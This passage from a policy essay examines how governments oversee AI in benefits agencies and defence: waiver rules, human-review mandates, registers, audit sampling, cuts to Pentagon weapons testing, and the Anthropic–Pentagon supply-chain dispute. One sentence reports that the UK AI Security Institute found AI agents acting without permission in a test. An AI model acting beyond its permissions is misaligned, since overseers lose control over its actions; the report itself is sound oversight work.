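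The government still treats the memorandum as current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, directs officials to keep the rules for national security systems as consistent with the earlier memorandum as is appropriate. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security also refers to the earlier memorandum in a directive that took effect in September.

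That directive shows how much a department can change by itself. It still forbids staff to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches or refusals of benefits. The previous version required human oversight for any AI used in significant or final decisions, but the new one requires it only for high-impact uses. It also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the prohibitions. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that the officer can do so without independent review, public notice or an expiry date. The officer cannot waive laws or government-wide policy, so the minimum practices in M-25-21 still apply. The ban on relying solely on AI is less protected from a waiver because it is the department's own rule.

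Some states have put their requirements into statutes, which a governor's officials cannot waive unless the statute lets them. Spatola names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states building stronger rules for government AI. Maryland's 2024 act relies mainly on inventories and impact assessments. Montana's 2025 act covers the reviewer in more detail. If an AI system produces a decision or recommendation that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges, a person in an appropriate and responsible position must review it and may reject it. The act gives the reviewer authority but does not specify what she must know or how much time she should have.

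### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and Lyngaas notes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that this leaves the word open to interpretation. A Pentagon official told him that, according to the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. The text does not support this, because it provides for approving autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

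The directive is more precise about what operators must know. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system does, and how to turn functions on and off. Controls built to that standard might have prevented the second Patriot shootdown of 2003. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

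Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or mass attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from the review, and this exemption seems to cover Patriot and Aegis. The rules on training and controls still apply to exempt weapons.

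The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover software that only proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that hits them. A broader definition still might not have saved the school in Minab, where every reviewer relied on the same wrong record.

The 2023 directive was still in effect in May 2026, but its details may have changed since. In June the White House memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. A Senate committee has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed them, the Pentagon could not rewrite them by itself. The Pentagon's wider principles on responsible AI are weaker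 than the directive because they come from a memo, not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, challenged the assumption behind most of these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and sorted them into three groups. The first restricted decisions made solely by software. The second required that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice. The third required "meaningful" human input, for example from people who understand the algorithm and consider other evidence. Article 22 belongs in the first group and Montana's act in the second, while the AI Act is closest to the third.

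Green concluded that all three approaches fail because people cannot do what the policies expect of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion does not help much if officials override the tool in the wrong cases, and neither explanations nor training reliably improves their judgment. He argued that the policies also do harm by making faulty tools look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier, who chose the tool, can blame the official who approved the output.

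His claim about human ability is too strong as a general rule. The hotline workers in Allegheny County often resisted wrong scores because they had information the model lacked. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that an agency cannot assume its reviewers will catch errors, and the experiments support that well.

Green would move the main burden from the reviewer to the institution, in two stages. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt the tool. M-25-21 already requires testing and an impact assessment in advance, but an agency can meet these requirements without testing its reviewers or getting outside approval.

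Testing the reviewers need not be expensive. If an agency put 100 known errors into a trial and staff caught 60, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 50% and 69%. That is precise enough to distinguish them from staff who catch only a third. The approval stage would take more time, and Pahlka could fairly object that it adds another layer of people who can say no. A legislature could limit both problems by requiring public approval only for tools that take away people's money, liberty or children.

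### What a named reviewer is for

Human review can be worth having even if reviewers catch few errors. When a named official makes a decision, the person affected knows whom to question, a court can demand that official's reasons, and the agency finds it harder to blame the computer. On this view, Green judges reviewers by how accurate their decisions are, although much of their value comes from making someone answerable.

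This is a strong argument for a right to reasons and an appeal, but a weaker one for having an official approve each output beforehand, because the law can grant those rights without such an official. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a formula would not be enough. The GDPR guarantees that explanation for decisions under Article 22, so an agency that adds a token reviewer may be able to argue that it owes less.

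A reviewer can also give only the reasons she knows. The Dutch officials who worked from unexplained risk scores could not have told parents anything useful about those scores. The defence of human review is therefore strongest when the official hearing the appeal has the full file and the power to change the result. Even then, review mainly protects people who appeal, and very few did in the Robodebt scheme.

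### Stopping one decision or the whole system

A caseworker who can reverse a faulty decision usually cannot stop the software from repeating the mistake in later cases. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece in FedScoop, calls for designated officials with the power to suspend a system. The laws and policies differ considerably on who gets that power.

| | Who can change one decision | Who can stop the system |
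|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A human reviewer | The data protection authority |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The agency's assigned overseers | The overseers, the agency, or the national market regulator |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Nobody under these powers | The Commission |
| M-25-21 | A human reviewer, where appropriate | The agency, which must stop if it does not comply |
| Homeland Security's directive | Human overseers of high-impact uses | The chief AI officer and other designated officials |
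| Directive 3000.09 | The operator | The operator, for that weapon; no official named for the whole type |

The AI Act has the strongest requirements on paper. It requires a stop button, and Article 26 obliges an agency to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to believe that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must also tell the provider and the national regulator, which can order the system off the market. If Robodebt had counted as AI, the legal advice of 2014 could have triggered the duty to suspend. But that duty falls first on the agency that chose the system, and the Australian department disregarded the advice.

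Outside bodies have less reason to protect a system they did not choose. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Courts can act even without a law on human oversight. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ended the use of SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to flag people for possible fraud. The judges found that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the risk model worked.

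Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, assess a US memorandum that places accountability for military AI in the chain of command, not with outside regulators. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict a system the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. This protects commanders from losing a tool in the middle of a war, and it makes sense that a supplier should not have a veto over the state. But it also removes a company's ability to act alone, which might have stopped a faulty system when the chain of command would not.

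Anyone with the power to suspend a system needs another way to get the work done. M-25-21 requires agencies to discontinue non-compliant uses safely, and the AI Act requires a halt in a safe state. But neither requires a benefits agency to keep enough trained staff to decide claims by hand while the software is off.

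## The staff, tests and suppliers on which state oversight depends

An agency can make little use of its power to stop a faulty system if its staff can't recognise the fault or have to ask the supplier what went wrong. Surveys, registers and audit reports give some idea of how well governments are equipped to check their systems, but most measure staffing, budgets and access, and few count the faults found.

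### Councils that struggle to judge what they buy

The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) reports on a survey of English councils conducted from December 2024 to February 2025. Among respondents, 95% were using or exploring AI. When asked what held them back, 62% named funding, 56% a lack of staff capabilities and 52% a lack of staff capacity.

Only a third of councils responded, and the association warns against applying the results to the rest. The share of all councils that lack skills could be anywhere from about 18%, if none of the other councils lack them, to 85%, if all of them do. The association also asked about barriers to deploying AI rather than checking it. A council may have nobody who can install a chatbot but still employ social workers who would notice a bad assessment.

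Of the councils using or exploring AI, 68% were paying outside suppliers or preparing to. Among those, 58% said that not knowing how to evaluate products was a moderate or great barrier, and 61% said the same of not understanding how AI was embedded in a product. A council that can't evaluate software before buying it will also find it hard to notice when an update makes it worse. A smaller share of councils reported each barrier than in the previous survey, which the association takes as a sign of growing understanding, although a different mix of councils may have answered.

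Fewer councils reported gains than barriers. Some 36% said staff had become more productive and 21% had saved money. In *AI in Local Government*, a review for the University of Birmingham, Fenning concludes that the efficiency gains can be real but that councils need stronger evidence and better capability. The County Councils Network's *County Spotlight shines a light on how councils are embracing technology* describes a separate survey of England's largest councils. Almost nine in ten used AI, and they too reported shortages of staff capacity, funding and training.

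### Registers with tools missing

Auditors can't examine a system they don't know about, so some governments publish lists of the AI they use. Britain's register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies describe what a tool does and how it affects decisions. The register grew slowly at first, and a parliamentary committee counted 33 records in January 2025, more than three years after the government launched the standard. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that 36 records were published over the previous few months, including records for a supercomputer that forecasts the weather and a tool that picks which garages inspectors should visit.

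By spring 2026 the register had 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The government had promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March 2025, and the article says it did so. This is progress, but the promise left out any tools the departments had missed, as well as the public bodies attached to them. The article gives no independent count of the tools in use, so readers can't tell from it how many are missing from the register.

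The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventories that 20 agencies compiled for fiscal year 2022. Five agencies gave comprehensive information for every use of AI they listed, while the other 15 agencies' inventories had gaps or errors. The Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, although the government had been developing the requirement since 2020. Its officials told GAO that they could not determine why it had not published one sooner, because they lacked documentation and the responsible staff had changed.

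The Internal Revenue Service listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of that growth came from better record-keeping, since 43 of the uses had begun before the first list but were not listed until 2023 or later. Just over half of the 126 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research projects. More than a quarter of the entries lacked an explanation of how the tool would benefit the agency.

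The auditors also found that the agency's list omitted several AI tools that officials said were meant to help build criminal cases. Software to identify possible insider threats took more than two and a half years to appear on the list. An error in either kind of tool could harm a person far more than an error in software that summarises meetings. The federal total of 3,611 uses is therefore approximate, and the missing entries may include important ones.

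The research and analytics unit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) said that 63 employees who had worked on AI, full-time or part-time, left during the staff cuts of 2025. The IRS still planned to use more AI, but had not worked out which skills it would need. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) was mainly concerned that the projects would fail. But the people who build a tool are often the ones who know its weak points, so their departure also makes it harder to check the tools that succeed. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include a workforce plan and better quality checks on its AI inventory.

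### What 300 files can reveal

Once auditors know that a system exists, they can take a random sample of its decisions. If a fault affects 1% of cases, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty case, because the chance that all 300 are free of the fault is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The auditors also have to recognise the faults in the files they check. If 1% of files are faulty and the auditors spot 60% of the faults they look at, each file has a 0.6% chance of leading to a discovery, and the chance of finding at least one fault in 300 files falls from about 95% to 1 − 0.994³⁰⁰, or about 84%. They would need to check 498 files to get back to 95%. At 18 minutes a file, that is about 150 hours of work, which most agencies could manage.

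Rarer faults are much harder to find this way. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of containing one, yet an agency that makes 40,000 decisions a month would wrong 40 people every month. Auditors can improve their chances if they guess correctly whom the fault affects. Suppose the 1% fault affects only seasonal workers, who make up 5% of claimants, and a fifth of them are affected. Auditors who checked 25 files from that group would have a 96% chance of finding the fault, even if they recognised it in only 60% of the affected files. Complaints, appeals and experienced caseworkers are the best sources for such guesses, which is another reason for an agency to keep them.

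All these figures hold only if the file contains some evidence of the fault. If an employer reports the wrong income and the agency copies it into the claimant's record, the decision will match the file, and auditors who read only the file will find nothing wrong, whether they check 300 cases or 30,000. The staff who reviewed the school in Minab as a target had the same problem.

A larger sample does not help here, because the auditors need a source that the system didn't use, such as the claimant's own payslips. Checking these takes longer than reading a file. If the auditors can do it for only 60 of the 300 cases, they have at most a 45% chance of finding a type of false record that affects 1% of cases.

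### Auditors with AI of their own

AI could relieve some of this pressure on auditors' time. As of March 2026, GAO's list of its own AI tools included one that searches and sorts findings from audits of organisations that spend federal money. Reading the audit reports by hand is slow, and patterns across hundreds of them are easy to miss. GAO's rules require that a person review AI-generated content before it informs an audit, and that the content rest on sources staff can verify.

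Brazil's federal audit court has used software called Alice since 2017 to read new public tenders and alert auditors to suspicious ones. Its main advantage is that auditors can question a tender before the government signs a contract. Similar software could compare every benefit decision with an independent record of earnings, so auditors would not have to rely on a sample that might miss a fault.

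These tools are reasonable evidence that AI can add to oversight capacity as well as to an agency's output. But GAO's list describes what its tools might achieve, not how many more faults its staff have found. An audit office could measure this with the planted-error trial suggested earlier for judges' clerks. It would also need to count false alarms, because each one takes up an auditor's time.

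### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to get an independent view of how weapons performed in realistic conditions. By law, no weapon system can go into full production without the office's approval, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The office's work covers weapons of every kind, including their software.

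In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut from 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. Other reports make the cut look larger because they count authorised civilian positions. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 such positions before the order, 106 of them filled. The table below combines these figures with those in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

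| | Before the order | After the order | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, including military | 94 | 46 | – |
| Authorised civilian positions | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 | – |
| Programmes per civilian position | 2.1 | 5.8 | About 3.8, if the list stayed at 173 |

Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that much of the office's work was redundant or went beyond what the law required and slowed the delivery of weapons. He also said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office's budget was about $377 million. In a speech that November, he defended the wider policy, saying "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers can die because a weapon arrives years late. The armed services also have their own test teams, and GAO accepts that the reorganisation streamlined some processes.

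Critics in both parties objected. Robert Behler, who led the office during President Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do the work the law required. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the order would in effect reverse a policy set by Congress. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon procurement, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the Air Force's own testers may lack the "clout" to get a problem fixed. The magazine adds that the need for expert testers will grow as weapons use more AI.

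A year after the order, the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, some in unfamiliar fields. They had also lost access to test data for about two months because Hegseth had ended support from the contractor that kept it. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the reorganisation abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. Some staff feared that the armed services would use that route to avoid tests.

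The office removed some programmes from its oversight list because testing had finished, or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the shorter list does not by itself prove that Pentagon testers are missing more faults. GAO reported a greater risk of faulty weapons reaching troops, but no confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because an office with fewer testers will confirm fewer faults even if there are more of them.

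The public can also see less of what the testers find. On 30 July 2026 the office moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a restricted network, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses. That worry is legitimate for new reports but less persuasive for old ones, which any foreign intelligence service could have copied years ago.

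In an August letter, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the law requires a public version of each report (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They also noted that by May the Pentagon had not given Congress the legally required analysis of how the reorganisation affected testing. One analyst told Military Times that without the reports Congress has much less information for deciding how to buy weapons (*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

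DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* calls for "significant and sustained investments" in the facilities and equipment needed to test AI and other new technology. But tests prevent accidents only if someone acts on the results. Testers had found the Patriot fault before 2003, and nobody acted on it.

### Two institutes that test AI models

Other bodies test the general-purpose models that many government tools depend on. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and said in 2025 that it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has been much smaller, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024.

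Neither government set up its institute with the legal power to demand a model from a developer or block its release, so both institutes negotiate access instead. Developers have let them test models before release, a stage that the European Commission's stronger powers mostly do not cover. But a developer can end a voluntary arrangement, and an institute that depends on the developer's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it in public.

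A state body with enough skilled staff can recognise misbehaviour that others miss, as the British institute did when it found agents acting without permission in its own July test. But the rest of the government does not automatically benefit from that skill. Neither institute routinely checks how a benefits office has connected a model to its records, or whether the office has misread the law, so a well-tested model could still produce thousands of unlawful decisions.

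### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When a state buys a model, its maker may also restrict what the state can do with it. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which draws on the company's court filing, reports that the Pentagon insisted that September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

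On 4 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This barred defence contractors from using the company's products in their work for the Pentagon, which also began removing Claude from its own systems. The US had started bombing Iran four days earlier, and the Pentagon was still relying on Claude, which ran inside Maven, when Hegseth made the declaration.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one and held that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

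The appeals court ruled two to one that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the military considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly and honestly. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

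On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that Congress aimed the law at hostile foreign actors and that the majority's reading could extend it to every government contractor. A former CIA director and several Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

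So far, the state has been able to refuse a product but not to override the maker's control over what it will do. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic remove the last two restrictions, though Anthropic could not keep it as a customer on its own terms. If the September ruling stands, a company that refuses a government's terms can also lose its business with other defence contractors. That threat may persuade other suppliers to accept "all lawful uses", whatever they think of the risks.

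The Pentagon has a good argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use a tool. No voter chose Anthropic's restrictions, and the company could change them at any time. But a contract that permits "all lawful uses" restricts the Pentagon only as much as the law does, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not define "appropriate" human judgement. Where the law is vague, a supplier's contract may contain the only precise limit. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into a statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

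The dispute was about permission, and winning it would not help either side find errors. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have revealed that a target database contained an old record of a school.

### Remedies, and the evidence for them

Planting errors for staff to catch is among the best-supported measures, although the evidence comes from outside government offices. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Airport security software addresses this problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards.

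The hypothetical benefits agency could copy this. Its reviewers check 2,000 random files a month, and about 30 of them (1.5%) contain errors. If a supervisor added 70 files with planted errors, about 5% of the files would contain errors. The extra files would take 21 of the reviewers' 600 hours and give the agency a running estimate of how many errors its reviewers catch. Nobody has shown that 5% is enough to keep people alert when they read files, which is a different task from searching pictures. Supervisors can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

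An agency can run drills without the system to find out whether its staff still know the work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls reasonably well, but many had trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The sample is small, but the result is worrying for benefits offices, where nearly all the work is mental. It also gives some reason to doubt that knowledge lasts longer than the visual skill the Polish endoscopists seem to have lost.

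If staff decided a random set of cases by hand every few months, the agency could compare their decisions with the software's. Where the two differed, a senior official could use the original documents to work out which was right. The same drill would test both the staff and the software.

Public registers of errors would provide information that registers of tools leave out. The British register describes what a tool is for, but a claimant's lawyer needs to know what has gone wrong with it. The Pentagon's test reports worked as such a register for weapons. LaPlante said that attention from the press and Congress to these reports made everyone more accountable. If tribunal rulings in Australia had been easy to find, other Robodebt recipients might have learned of the fault years earlier. These examples support the idea but don't measure its effect. A register may discourage staff from reporting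 errors unless the agency protects those who do, and fraudsters can use it to find weak checks.

Contracts can make it easier to leave a supplier. In a 2025 memorandum on buying AI, the White House told agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor, for example by making sure they can move their data. A benefits agency would also need the logs of past decisions, notice before each update, and a period in which the old system keeps running while staff set up a replacement. Without such protections, an agency can lose access to its data, as the test office did for two months when the contract ended. GAO has since asked whether the Pentagon should have its own data store. That is only one case, and contract terms would not have prevented the dispute with Anthropic, but they could affect how much work stops during the next one.

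A benefits agency that suspends its software needs people who can decide claims by hand, because it has no second set of answers like the teachers' estimates in England. If the hypothetical agency makes 40,000 decisions a month and each takes 45 minutes by hand, the work would take 30,000 hours a month. That would require about 214 full-time staff working 140 hours each.

Few finance ministries would pay for 214 people to stand by. But the agency would need only about 22 if it kept paying existing claimants at their last rate and decided only the most urgent tenth of cases by hand. In ordinary months, these staff could carry out the random audits and drills, which would also keep them in practice. Some claimants would receive too much while the system was off, and the agency would have to correct those payments later.
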